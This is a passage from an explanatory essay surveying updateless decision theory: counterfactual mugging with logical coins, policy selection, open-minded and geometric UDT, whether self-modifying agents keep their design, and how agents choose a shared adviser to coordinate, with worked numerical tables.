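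Whether this works depends on how Omega imagines the agent. The imagined agent would also calculate the digit. If its calculation gives the false result, it believes the digit is odd and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing. If its calculation still gives the true result, it can tell it is in an impossible situation, and it pays. Omega could try to change the result of every calculation of the digit, but there are infinitely many ways to calculate pi, including some that are disguised, some that include error checks, and some that nobody has invented yet. To keep the false result consistent, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

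Omega might instead change only the calculations it recognises. Two agents could then know the same digit and follow the same policy, yet only the one that calculates in an obscure way would get paid. The post concludes that such a problem is unfair because it rewards agents for how they think rather than what they do. It also argues that there are no mathematically impossible worlds for an agent to care about, and that the point of setting mathematical facts aside is to influence the calculation that a predictor runs.

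(An earlier attempt, *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, went wrong at a nearby point. Its agent was updateless about which mathematical theory holds, when it needed to be updateless about the results of computations.)

The post also suggests a way to decide which facts to use. Suppose that Omega's coin is a bit, and that a second bit gives a clue to it. If the clue is 1, the coin is 1 with probability 75 percent. If the clue is 0, the coin is 0 with the same probability. Both clues are equally likely. On a 1, Omega pays 2 dollars if the agent would have paid 1 dollar on a 0. The agent can decide how to behave before it sees the clue, or look first. If it looks first, its best policy depends on whether Omega keeps the clue the same when it imagines the coin coming out differently:

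| Policy | Omega keeps the clue as it was | Omega always imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the clue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue is 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

If Omega keeps the original clue, the agent gains by using it, because paying is worth ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 1 = 1.25 dollars after a clue of 1 and −0.25 dollars after a clue of 0. If Omega always imagines a clue of 0, an agent that pays only after a clue of 1 sometimes pays but never receives the reward.

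More generally, an agent should use every fact that the predictor holds fixed, and choose a policy only over the facts that the predictor varies. The proof is Good's proof that free information does no harm, with policies in place of actions. It relies on ordinary probability theory, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. Still, the rule gives an agent a better test of which facts to use than the age of a belief. To apply the test, though, the agent has to know how others are imagining it.

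Often an agent doesn't need to pretend that mathematics is different. In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, someone imagined Omega offering money if the second prime number had been 4. Taken alone, this is a bad deal. Demski observed that an agent might still accept it if Omega picks its statements by a fair process that is equally likely to produce true ones. Suppose Omega draws a position in pi at random. If the digit there is even, Omega pays the agent, provided the agent would have paid if Omega had drawn a position with an odd digit. Even an agent that knows every digit of pi should then pay when the digit is odd, because the policy has an expected value of 4,950 dollars before the draw. The agent sets aside only which position Omega drew, just as it could set aside the result of a coin flip.

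### Early beliefs as common ground

Policy selection gives exact copies a shared basis for choosing a policy. If two copies run the same inductor with the same f, and neither has fed private observations into its inductor by stage f(n), their prices at that stage are identical. Each can work out the policy those prices favour, even if the copies later work on different theorems.

Agents with different programs can't rely on this. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski compares UDT agents to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without being allowed to peek. People can often assume that others start from similar beliefs, because everyone has spent a long time learning about the same world. If they all set aside what they have learned, they lose that reason to expect agreement. An early inductor's prices depend heavily on arbitrary details of its design,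 and two designers have no reason to choose the same details. So agents that aren't copies may have less in common if they go back to an earlier stage of mathematical thought.

Demski suspects that agents have to learn what to expect of each other, by playing repeated games or imagining them. Repetition creates many chances to cooperate, but it also allows many bad outcomes to become stable. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves one for agents that face decisions repeatedly and can't perform every relevant calculation. Learning therefore doesn't ensure that agents end up with a good plan.

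Since thinking for longer is a kind of updating, Demski argues that UDT could work as intended only if an agent's early beliefs reflected everything its later calculations might show, so that it could choose a policy that handles each result. Nobody has found beliefs like that. At the least, the agent should be able to tell from its early beliefs how poor they are, so that it puts off its choice. Demski still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about observations but no longer thought it made sense for mathematics. Treating the two differently made him uncomfortable, because he expected no clean division between them. In a more recent essay, *coherent care*, he defends UDT but says it has a real drawback, which is the question of which mathematical truths a prior should include.

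### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on one of Soto's essays proposed accepting the division, so that the agent updates on the results of its own calculations but stays updateless about what it observes. The commenter argued that such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly, so it has less cause to join a commitment race, in which agents rush to bind themselves before they learn what others have done. The commenter added that the agent can still cooperate in the situations that are common in practice.

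The agent would do badly in counterfactual muggings with mathematical coins, but the commenter expected these to be rare. If one came up, the agent might commit beforehand, for example by building another agent that pays. The commenter also saw the appeal of treating both kinds of uncertainty alike, but was "horrified by the mess" that comes from being updateless about logic.

Soto replied that the line between the two kinds of fact may not be sharp. He cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths that hold by meaning or logic alone from truths about the world. The commenter did not see the line as fuzzy, because given a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive, one can define an agent that updates on whatever it calculates internally and on nothing that comes through the channel. Someone else in the discussion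 drew the line differently, saying that an agent with unlimited computing power could settle every mathematical question by itself but would still need observations to find out which world it is in.

Each of these definitions is reasonably sharp, but they classify some cases differently. Suppose a digit of pi, instead of a coin, decides whether Ada or Ben is the giver, and Ada reads the digit off a calculator's screen. Under the first definition she has made an observation, so she sets the digit aside and gives, but under the second she has learned a mathematical truth, so she updates on it and refuses. The commenter asked why agents would need to share a classification, since they could discuss the borderline cases. Ada and Ben can't discuss anything, so Soto's objection has more force for them than for agents that can.

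In the other reply, Soto granted that everyone might draw the same line, but asked whether everyone would respect it. If an agent were sure that all the others updated on mathematics and had ways to deter exploitation, it could update on mathematics too. But some agents may see an advantage in committing before they have thought much. Soto expected situations equivalent to the mugging to arise in bargaining. The commenter asked why it should matter that a few agents are updateless about logic, and wanted an example in which an agent needs to be. The commenter thought Soto's account of bargaining showed logical updatelessness causing terrible decisions, and took that as a reason to avoid it.

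Soto and the commenter also disagreed about the commitment meant to cover the rare muggings. Soto pointed out that an agent would have to make it before thinking much about anything, so it might be a bad one. The commenter had not meant it as a full solution and was willing to lose some value. The exchange ended without an example.

Agent Simulates Predictor is a better example than the mugging. The predictor's conclusion is the result of a computation, so an agent that updates on computations will work it out, take both boxes and get 100 dollars instead of a million. This requires only a partner with less computing power than the agent, not an exotic prior or a digit of pi. The proposal suits an agent whose partners and predictors are at least as capable as it is, because it can't calculate their conclusions before it acts, but it suits the most capable agent in a group much less well.

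The case also shows that thinking *can* be penalised under the proposal, since the agent would do better if it stopped before working out the predictor's conclusion. Similarly, if Ada follows the first definition, she gives when she has only read the digit on the screen, but refuses once she has calculated it herself. Ben would do the same in her place, so both miss the average gain of 1 they would have had if neither had done the calculation. A commenter under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* made a related point, that an agent that thinks more can become too hard to predict and so lose a chance to cooperate.

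In most coordination problems, however, who gains and who loses doesn't depend on the mathematical facts, and the agent can't learn from them what its partner has concluded. A theorem about how to price a bicycle is equally true whether the seller meets a rich buyer or a poor one. Sellers who set it aside would gain nothing and would set worse prices. An agent can safely use results like that, and it needs policy selection or something similar only for the few calculations whose results would change how others treat it.

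## Can an updateless agent find out that its prior was wrong?

An updateless agent responds to what it observes, but it never changes the probabilities it uses to choose its policy. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) explores the consequences using a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. A week after the agent has paid 100 dollars on tails, Omega returns to ask for another 100 because of the same toss, and says it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

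Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 4,950 dollars on average for every week, so UDT keeps paying. After ten years the agent has paid about 52,000 dollars over a coin toss whose result it has known all along. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

But feeling foolish doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. The coin was fair, so the agent's prior was right about it, and Omega's later visits give the agent no new evidence. Commenters pointed out that the weekly game is much like a single mugging with higher stakes, and one of them added up fifty years of payments and still thought it a good bet. Demski later accepted that the example only persuades people who already share his intuition.

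An ordinary updateless agent with a wrong prior can sometimes still learn, as long as that prior allows for the truth. In *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. It then asks for 10 dollars if that toss lands on one side, say tails, and pays 100 if it lands on the other.

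Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. After nine tails out of nine, the chance of another tails is 10/11, and paying breaks even on average. After ten tails out of ten, the chance is 11/12, and paying loses 83 cents on average, so the agent refuses. It has learned from the tosses without changing its prior, as the agent with Dai's urn did.

Omega might instead reward the agent according to how likely it was, before it saw any practice tosses, to pay. In that case Omega isn't holding those tosses fixed, so the agent should ignore them and pay even after ten tails.

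This kind of learning can fail if the prior leaves out the truth altogether, or if it includes possibilities in which the agent is rewarded for ignoring what it has learned.

### Thinking of a new possibility

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed *Open-Minded Updatelessness* in 2023 for agents whose priors leave something out. They worry that a commitment race will push agents to commit before they have thought of everything that matters, such as what their bargaining partners consider fair.

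A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its plan when it thinks of something new. This may leave it without a plan, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids its next move. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with, given every possibility it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that looks best under this new prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

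Revising a prior in this way differs from conditioning on an observation, because the agent adds the new possibility but still sets aside the observation that brought it to mind. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver, Alice, gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash.

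The other driver moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would respond to a dare by daring, and dares if she would respond by swerving. A "crazy predictor" dares whatever she would do. If c is the probability of a crazy predictor, her two main policies compare like this:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
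|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is better if c is below 10 percent, and swerving is better if c is above that.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans always to dare and expects the other driver to swerve, but he dares. She now thinks of the crazy type and asks how likely she should have considered it before the game:

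- If her answer is 20 percent, always daring was worth −2 on average, so she swerves.
- If her answer is 5 percent, always daring was worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes.

In the second case Alice can tell that the predictor is crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen that she would dare and would have swerved. She still dares, whereas an updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, so open-mindedness doesn't make her updateful.

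In the first case a normal predictor can exploit her. He dares so that she will think of the crazy type and swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé, Clifton and Kollin therefore define a second version of open-mindedness, in which the agent keeps its old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit it in this way. That agent always dares here and crashes if the predictor really is crazy. No version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under the revised prior. The three writers prefer the version that follows that policy.

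Their preference seems reasonable. If Alice had thought of crazy predictors before the game and given them a probability of 20 percent, her best policy would already have been to swerve when the other driver dares. A normal predictor would then have dared, and she would have lost the same amount. When she learns about crazy predictors later, a normal predictor gains because her ignorance no longer protects her, but she ends up with the same policy.

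Exploitation is a more serious problem if she sets her priors badly. Suppose she gives equal probability to every type of driver she can think of. If she had thought of only one other type, a single dare raises the probability of the crazy type from zero to one half, and she swerves. She would have to think of ten types to bring that probability down to 10 percent. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider this rule unrealistic and suggest that she estimate how often evolution, or whatever else produces her opponents, would produce a crazy one.

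Philosophers have proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If Alice gave two types 75 and 25 percent and now gives a third 20 percent, the first two fall to 60 and 20. But the rule gives her no way to set the 20 percent. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones.

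Macé, Clifton and Kollin think an agent should also be able to revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting priors, although they leave this out of their model. Alice might decide that giving every type equal probability was a mistake, and lower the probability of the crazy type from 50 percent to 5 percent. She would then go back to daring without having thought of any new type of driver or learned anything about the driver she faces.

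### The lizards

Demski is more concerned with possibilities that the prior does contain. Even if the agent has good evidence that Omega's offer is real, UDT will pay only if nothing else in its prior outweighs the offer. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that something probably will, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds.

In Demski's example, the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward an agent that would behave that way on Earth. Say the reward is worth 6,000 dollars. Under the prior, paying Omega is then worth ½ × 4,950 = 2,475 dollars, and refusing is worth ½ × 6,000 = 3,000 dollars. The agent refuses, even after years on Earth with no sign of a lizard government. The game with No-mega had the same structure, but there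 the agent had only just learned which being it faced.

A lower prior probability helps only if the reward is limited. If the agent gives Lizard World one chance in a million, the lizards would have to offer about 4.95 billion dollars to change its decision.

One commenter asked whether ordinary, updateful agents have the same problem. Such an agent might never eat apples because it believes a hidden god will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski replied that UDT has this problem as well as the Lizard World problem. Evidence can't rule out a hidden god, but it can show an agent that it lives on Earth, and only an updateful agent then stops caring about Lizard World.

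Another commenter expected the strange worlds to cancel out, since for every world that rewards an action there might be one that punishes it. Demski admitted he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel. He still expected an agent with a broad prior would often respond more to imaginary worlds than to the one it can see.

The open-mindedness that Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe is of limited help. An agent that has never conceived of lizards is safe until it conceives of them. An agent that already gives them a high probability has to decide that its prior was unreasonable, and seeing no lizards on Earth gives it no reason to. In the weekly mugging, this agent also pays forever, because it always knew that the coin might land tails.

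### Letting old evidence in

Demski's essay goes further by describing an agent whose ordinary evidence eventually changes its prior. Let Pₖ be the agent's original prior conditioned on everything it has observed up to time k. At time t, the agent follows the policy that UDT recommends under

P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit but may lag far behind t.

Demski calls this condition Eventual Learning. It resembles policy selection, which also has an early stage that moves forward over time. In Eventual Learning, though, the agent conditions on its observations up to a certain point, and that point moves forward.

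For example, let f(t) be the number of weeks divided by 100, rounded down. If the agent sees the coin land in week 1, it plans through week 99 as though it hadn't seen the result. In week 100 it starts to use that result and stops paying. Before the toss, the expected value of this policy is 99 × 4,950 = 490,050 dollars. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would pay every time, since each result would be too recent to affect its choice. The agent would also stop obeying the lizards once f(t) reached the week in which it realised that it lived on Earth.

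The delay is arbitrary. With this f, an agent pays Omega if Omega asks soon after the toss but refuses if Omega waits two years to ask. Before the toss, the agent would also rather turn itself into one that pays forever, since each extra week is worth another 4,950 dollars to it. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, saying that any agent that updates has a reason to make itself more updateless. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an agent using UDT can refuse to learn, and that people who apply UDT tacitly assume the agent has learned what problem it faces. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

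Demski also considers leaving UDT as it is and restricting the prior, so that what an agent does in one possible world can have only a limited effect on others. This would eliminate the lizards and the endless mugging. But the critic replies that if reality does allow larger effects, the restriction amounts to advising people to be deluded, and Demski concedes that reality doesn't rule such effects out.

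A reviewer of the essay thought no theory could remove the conflict. To learn, an agent eventually has to act on something like its updated beliefs, and it then stops keeping its commitments to a world that turned out not to exist. The reviewer compared this to exploring a place that may contain deadly traps, where the caution that keeps an explorer alive also prevents it from learning what is there.

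### A bargain between possible selves

Scott Garrabrant and a forum user called Diffractor suggested to Demski that an updateless agent might choose its policy by bargaining between its possible selves instead of maximising an average over them. Maximising the average can mean choosing a policy that ruins one self if the others gain enough, but that self would refuse the policy if its agreement were required.

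Demski uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get with no deal. In his example, Omega visits five times about the same toss, and the agent has 500 dollars. He assumes that with no deal both selves end up with nothing.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
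| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best bargain, the agent pays twice. An agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times, which is worth 25,250 dollars on average, compared with 10,400 for paying twice. Bargaining supports the intuition that an agent should help a nonexistent self for a while but not forever.

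But the answer depends heavily on the assumption that both selves get nothing without a deal. If they would instead keep their 500 dollars, the self that sees tails can only lose by paying, so it won't agree to pay even once. Demski sees this difficulty and suggests that the two selves might accept muggings as part of a larger bargain that benefits both. He also hopes that bargaining could justify giving the lizards little influence, because they ask for too much, but he hasn't worked this out.

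### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the idea into an explicit rule for an agent that is unsure which values or prior it ought to have. Demski's main case is an AI whose designers want it to serve human values but don't know exactly what those are.

A commenter on his earlier essay had argued that ordinary UDT can already learn such things. Suppose one envelope contains 100 dollars, opening the other costs 10,000 dollars, and a long calculation shows which is which. An agent using UDT will do the calculation if it has time and then open the envelope with the 100 dollars, without revising its prior.

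Demski agrees that this often works. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows. The AI can make rainbows worth 100 if people value rainbows, or puppies worth 90 if they value puppies. UDT finds out which they value, because finding out and making that is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

UDT can fail to act on what people value if each set of values also covers worlds in which people value something else. Puppy-lovers of this kind want puppies to exist even in the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 on average, because rainbow-lovers count the rainbows in both worlds. Making what people value is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even if people turn out to value puppies.

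Geometric UDT starts from a fallback policy b, which is whatever an updateful agent would do. It divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and chooses the policy p that maximises the product, over all i, of

E(u | Hᵢ, p) − E(u | Hᵢ, b),

where u is utility. Each factor is the amount that one hypothesis gains over the fallback. In a second version, Demski raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability. With Demski's numbers, no policy gives one hypothesis more than the fallback without giving the other less, so the AI finds out what people value and makes that.

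With different numbers, the hypotheses can trade. Suppose both sets of values are nosy and the two worlds are equally likely. In the world where people value puppies, the AI can make puppies worth 50 or rainbows worth 120. In the world where people value rainbows, it can make puppies worth 60 or rainbows worth 100.

| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Average | Product of gains |
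|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 220 | 110 | Ruled out |
| Always make puppies | 110 | 0 | 55 | Ruled out |
| Make what people don't value | 60 | 120 | 90 | 10 × 20 = 200 |

Ordinary UDT picks rainbows everywhere because that has the highest average. Geometric UDT picks the last row, which is better than the fallback under both hypotheses. (The rule has to exclude any policy that does worse than the fallback under some hypothesis. Otherwise losses of 30 and 40 would multiply to 1,200 and beat everything in the table, a flaw that a commenter spotted.)

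Strangely, if people in fact love puppies, the AI fills their world with rainbows, and in return they get the puppies it would have made in a world that doesn't exist. They are better off by their own nosy values. Someone who thinks it's foolish to pay Omega after the coin lands tails will probably think this is foolish too.

The last row is also what ordinary UDT would choose if it gave the puppy hypothesis a probability of two thirds. That row would then average 80, compared with about 73 for either product everywhere. Demski calls such probabilities a "fair prior", as opposed to the agent's "honest prior", which here is one half. Geometric UDT therefore still maximises expected utility under a single prior, but that prior reflects a bargain as well as the agent's beliefs.

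A commenter under *Geometric UDT* thought that ordinary UDT gave the right answer, because if neither set of values depends on which world is real, the AI may as well make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski replied that this would be true if the even odds fully described what people want. But if the odds express uncertainty about people's actual values, rainbows everywhere could be a disaster by those values, and the designers can avoid it without knowing which values those are.

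The rule blocks every trade if the prior contains two hypotheses that assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product never rises above zero, even for trades between other hypotheses that would leave the pair no worse off. Demski expects a very broad prior to contain an opposite for every hypothesis. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" that very probably includes human values.

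To apply the rule, someone must also decide what counts as a separate hypothesis, and this choice can change what the agent does. If "the coin is fair" is one hypothesis, paying Omega raises its value by 4,950 dollars, and the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the tails hypothesis 100 dollars worse off than the fallback, and the agent refuses. Similarly, Ada gives to Ben if one hypothesis covers both results of their coin toss, but not if "the coin picks Ada" is a hypothesis by itself, because that hypothesis rules out the gift. In geometric UDT, the question of scope thus becomes how to divide the prior into hypotheses, which Demski's rule for combining them doesn't settle.

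### Would the agent keep its own design?

An agent that could rewrite itself might still undo any arrangement for learning. In 2024 Demski pointed out that nobody had proved UDT agents would keep their own design. In 2025 Demski and colleagues proved some first results, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it.

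Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. A policy may include actions that modify how the agent will respond to later observations. The theorem assumes that for every such policy, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. (A robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits and then act as if it had.) It also assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour always have the same expected utility. Under these assumptions, no policy with self-modification is strictly better than all policies without it. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a later choice.

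UDT1 chooses one action at a time, so it does have to trust its later choices. But it can also fail to coordinate with itself, as the copies with different numbers did, and it would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. A second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if any policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. The trust then comes almost entirely from the assumption. A third theorem replaces it with five narrower ones:

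- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and it can't force further modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a response by self-modification is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself and giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in the best pair.** For any two observations, the agent expects that if it picks one response by working out the best pair, it will do at least as well as the best pair it can name.
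- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair in which the other response involves no self-modification.
- **Knowledge of the procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know which actions it will take.

Under these assumptions, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues think the third assumption is too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which no known practical system does in full.

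The fairness assumptions may fail for agents that coordinate with others like themselves. Before these theorems appeared, a commenter on Demski's 2024 essay compared a person programming an AI to take some action with the AI choosing that action itself a thousand years later. The person's choice is probably evidence about what other people choose, whereas the AI's choice is evidence about what other advanced AIs choose. So the two choices could have different consequences even though they lead to the same behaviour. Demski thought a theorem would have to rule out such cases by assumption, but he didn't think the example weakened the idea behind UDT much.

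All three theorems use a single prior throughout, so they don't cover an agent that revises its prior. In the weekly mugging, an agent that follows Eventual Learning has a motive to rewrite itself, as Demski's critic said. Macé, Clifton and Kollin give three reasons an open-minded agent might close its mind. Staying open may take too much computation, the agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or others may treat a closed-minded agent better. The last is likely to matter in coordination, because a fixed policy is easier for a partner to predict.

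### Which revisions are safe?

Some revisions to the prior would let an agent abandon a plan after seeing the result, which updatelessness was meant to prevent. Suppose the coin picks Ada, and she then decides she should have suspected that it was biased towards her. If she now thinks its chance of picking her was above three quarters, giving looks like a bad plan even from before the toss. She keeps her money and can still call herself updateless. If Ben would make a similar excuse when picked, they both lose the benefit of the plan.

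Ada can test a revision to her prior by asking whether she would also have made it if the coin had picked Ben. If she examined the coin before the toss and found a dent, she would have made the same revision either way. If she thinks of the revision only because she has to pay, it fails the test.

Alice can't use this test as it stands, because she thinks of crazy predictors only when the other driver dares. She can still try to keep the dare from influencing her estimate by asking how common she would have thought such drivers were if a friend had mentioned them the day before. The definition of open-mindedness requires something like this, because the new prior has to be one she should have had at the outset. But whether she swerves or risks a crash depends on whether her estimate is 9 percent or 11, and she has to make it while the other car is coming towards her.

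Soto's trade-off applies to priors too. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that another agent might punish an agent for any revision, even a change only in which beliefs it endorses. Demski replied that he was willing to assume that such punishments don't happen in order to get clean results, provided the theory also did tolerably well when they did. He added that an agent in a repeated situation can pay Omega some of the time and get part of the benefit of both approaches. The commenter answered that the agent still has to choose between them each time.

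Coordination also depends on whether each agent can foresee the other's revisions. Suppose Ada and Ben play every week, with a single coin toss at the start deciding who gives, and both follow Eventual Learning with the 100-week delay. The one the coin picks will give for 99 weeks and then stop. Each can work this out before the toss, and each expects to gain 99 on average. If one instead revises whenever a new possibility comes to mind, the gifts may stop in the second week, and the other cannot plan for that.

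## How does the right scope depend on which agents are coordinating?

How much an agent must set aside depends on whom it wants to coordinate with. Ada and Ben only have to set aside which of them is the giver, because they reason alike and share almost everything else. Agents with different histories, programs or goals have to set aside much more to reach the same plan.

### Following the same adviser

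In a forum thread, Richard Ngo proposed a way to think about all these cases, though he called it vague and speculative. He considers two agents, A and B, that would both gain from cooperating. Cooperating would take a long series of actions, with many chances for each agent to gain a small advantage at the other's expense. A deal of the form "if you do X, I'll do Y" can't cover every such chance in advance, so Ngo suggests that they agree instead on "if you follow Z's advice, I will too", where Z is someone both regard as fair and competent. If A later discovers a way to cheat that neither had thought of, Z would advise against it.

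A and B don't need access to Z, as long as each can work out what Z would advise. The same is true of the standpoint that Ada and Ben share. Ngo describes UDT as the special case in which A and B choose Z by forgetting information until neither knows whether it is A or B.

On this view, an agent that decides what to set aside is choosing a less informed agent as its adviser, and it has to choose without looking at what the adviser would recommend. Suppose A and B must divide ten coins, and each can think of an adviser who would give it nine. If each picks an adviser for that recommendation, they will never pick the same one. They need some other reason for their choice, such as the adviser's fairness or fame.

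Listening to a less informed agent can also give an agent a reason to consider the interests of one it knows can't exist. In another thread, a commenter imagined an agent, O, that knows the hundredth digit of pi is odd. An agent, E, that correctly knows the digit is even can't exist, so O seems to have no reason to care what E would want. But another agent, U, hasn't calculated the digit, so its plan takes both O and E into account. If O follows that plan, it takes E into account too.

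### Copies, branches and strangers

For two branches of a single agent, an easy choice of Z is their last common ancestor, the most recent version of the agent that both have in their past.

Suppose someone copies an agent, puts one copy in a red room and the other in a blue room, and a minute later both have to act. Their last common ancestor is the agent just before the copying, which knows everything they know except what happened in that minute. Each copy can follow that agent's plan without giving up much knowledge, using the colour of its room as Dai's copies used their numbers.

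Branches that split years ago have a much less informed common ancestor. Suppose Clara, aged twenty, is about to open a letter about a job in Lisbon. In one possible history she gets the job and moves there, and in another she stays at home. Thirty years later, the two possible Claras have different careers, friends and opinions, and they want to act on one plan. Their last common ancestor is Clara just before she opened the letter. She knows nothing of the thirty years that followed, and she may never have thought of the problem they face.

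They can do better than this if they can tell which later facts they share. A medical discovery on another continent probably didn't depend on Clara's letter, so each Clara can assume that the other knows about it too. Each can therefore work out, and follow, the advice of an imaginary Clara who has read thirty years of medical news but hasn't opened the letter. It is hard to decide what this imaginary Clara should know, because the letter may have affected many things in the real Clara's life without her realising it.

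Ngo gives two reasons to expect more mistakes from an agent that defers to its distant past. First, an early self has to foresee more, and its forecasting errors compound over time. Second, an agent that honours every commitment it would have made at any earlier time gives a manipulator many past selves to target. If Clara honours any commitment she would have made on any day in thirty years, that is nearly 11,000 selves. If each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of agreeing to something foolish, the chance that at least one agrees is about two in three. Ngo thinks that requiring stronger reasons for commitments might deal with both problems.

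Someone replied that UDT uses the policy of one idealised past self with unlimited computing power, rather than collecting commitments from many past selves. This answers the point about manipulation, but a real agent has no such past self to consult. The reply also acknowledged that UDT assumes unchanging preferences. If Clara wanted fame at twenty and both older Claras want a quiet life, a plan that suited her at twenty may suit neither of them.

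Distant strangers have no common ancestor, so they also have to agree on what to forget. Suppose A and B come from different planets. If A sets aside everything it knows about its body and its planet, and B also sets aside its theories of physics, they end up with different standpoints and perhaps different plans. Ngo suggests that if they could forget things in several orders, they might try every order and follow the combined advice of the resulting council of standpoints. With ten things to forget, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. A and B would also have to choose the same way of combining the advice without being able to discuss it.

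The table compares the three cases. The last column lists what each agent gives up only while it chooses the plan.

| Partners | What divides them | What Z may know | What each gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a minute apart | What each saw in that minute | Everything up to the copying | A minute of observations |
| Branches that split thirty years ago | Different lives, and perhaps different values | What their ancestor knew, plus later facts they can tell they share | Most of what it has learned from its own life since |
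| Distant strangers | Nearly everything, perhaps including their goals and ways of reasoning | Only what both would think to keep | Most of its particular knowledge, and often its preferred plan |

Some people doubt that an agent should set aside anything for strangers it knows about only through reasoning. Under a post about trade without causal contact, one commenter argued that for every imagined partner who wants something from an agent, there are countless rivals who want something else. Another thought each such partner was too improbable to be worth thinking about. These objections are much weaker for copies and branches, because an agent has good evidence about how its copy reasons and no comparable reason to believe in a rival that would reward the opposite.

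### Choosing an obvious Z

Strangers need a Z that each of them would think of, even if it isn't the best one. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. People pick it without communicating because each expects the others to notice it too. For example, two friends who lose each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower, although a café would be more comfortable.

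If A and B follow the same religion, Ngo suggests they could choose its central figure. If they follow different religions, they could adopt whatever compromise the two central figures would have reached. He also imagines a "Buddha Decision Theory", in which an agent keeps every commitment the Buddha would have made for it if he had known its situation. This may make it easier for the agent to coordinate with people who also look to the Buddha, but it will make it harder to coordinate with copies of itself that haven't thought of the theory, since those copies would be more likely to consult their own past self. The Buddha might also make commitments that serve his interests instead of the agent's.

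Ngo sketches how an agent could compare the candidates. For each candidate K, it estimates how likely the other agent is to follow each candidate J, given that the agent itself follows K. It then picks the K with the highest expected value:

EU(K) = Σ P(J | K) · u(K, J), summed over all J,

where u(K, J) is what the agent gets if it follows K and the other follows J.

Suppose coordination is worth something only when both agents follow the same candidate. An agent can consult its own past self, whose plans suit it well, or a famous teacher, whose plans suit it less well. With some invented numbers, the best choice depends on the partner:

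| Partner | Candidate | Chance that the partner follows it too | Value if both do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | The agent's past self | 95 percent | 10 | 9.5 |
| A copy | The teacher | 40 percent | 6 | 2.4 |
| A stranger | The agent's past self | 1 percent | 10 | 0.1 |
| A stranger | The teacher | 50 percent | 6 | 3 |

Ngo has the agent do this calculation for the candidates rather than directly for its actions because the correlations are easier to estimate for broad commitments. An agent may have little idea how its fortieth move in a long game relates to a stranger's fortieth move, but a much better idea whether a stranger who thinks about the problem would also settle on a famous teacher.

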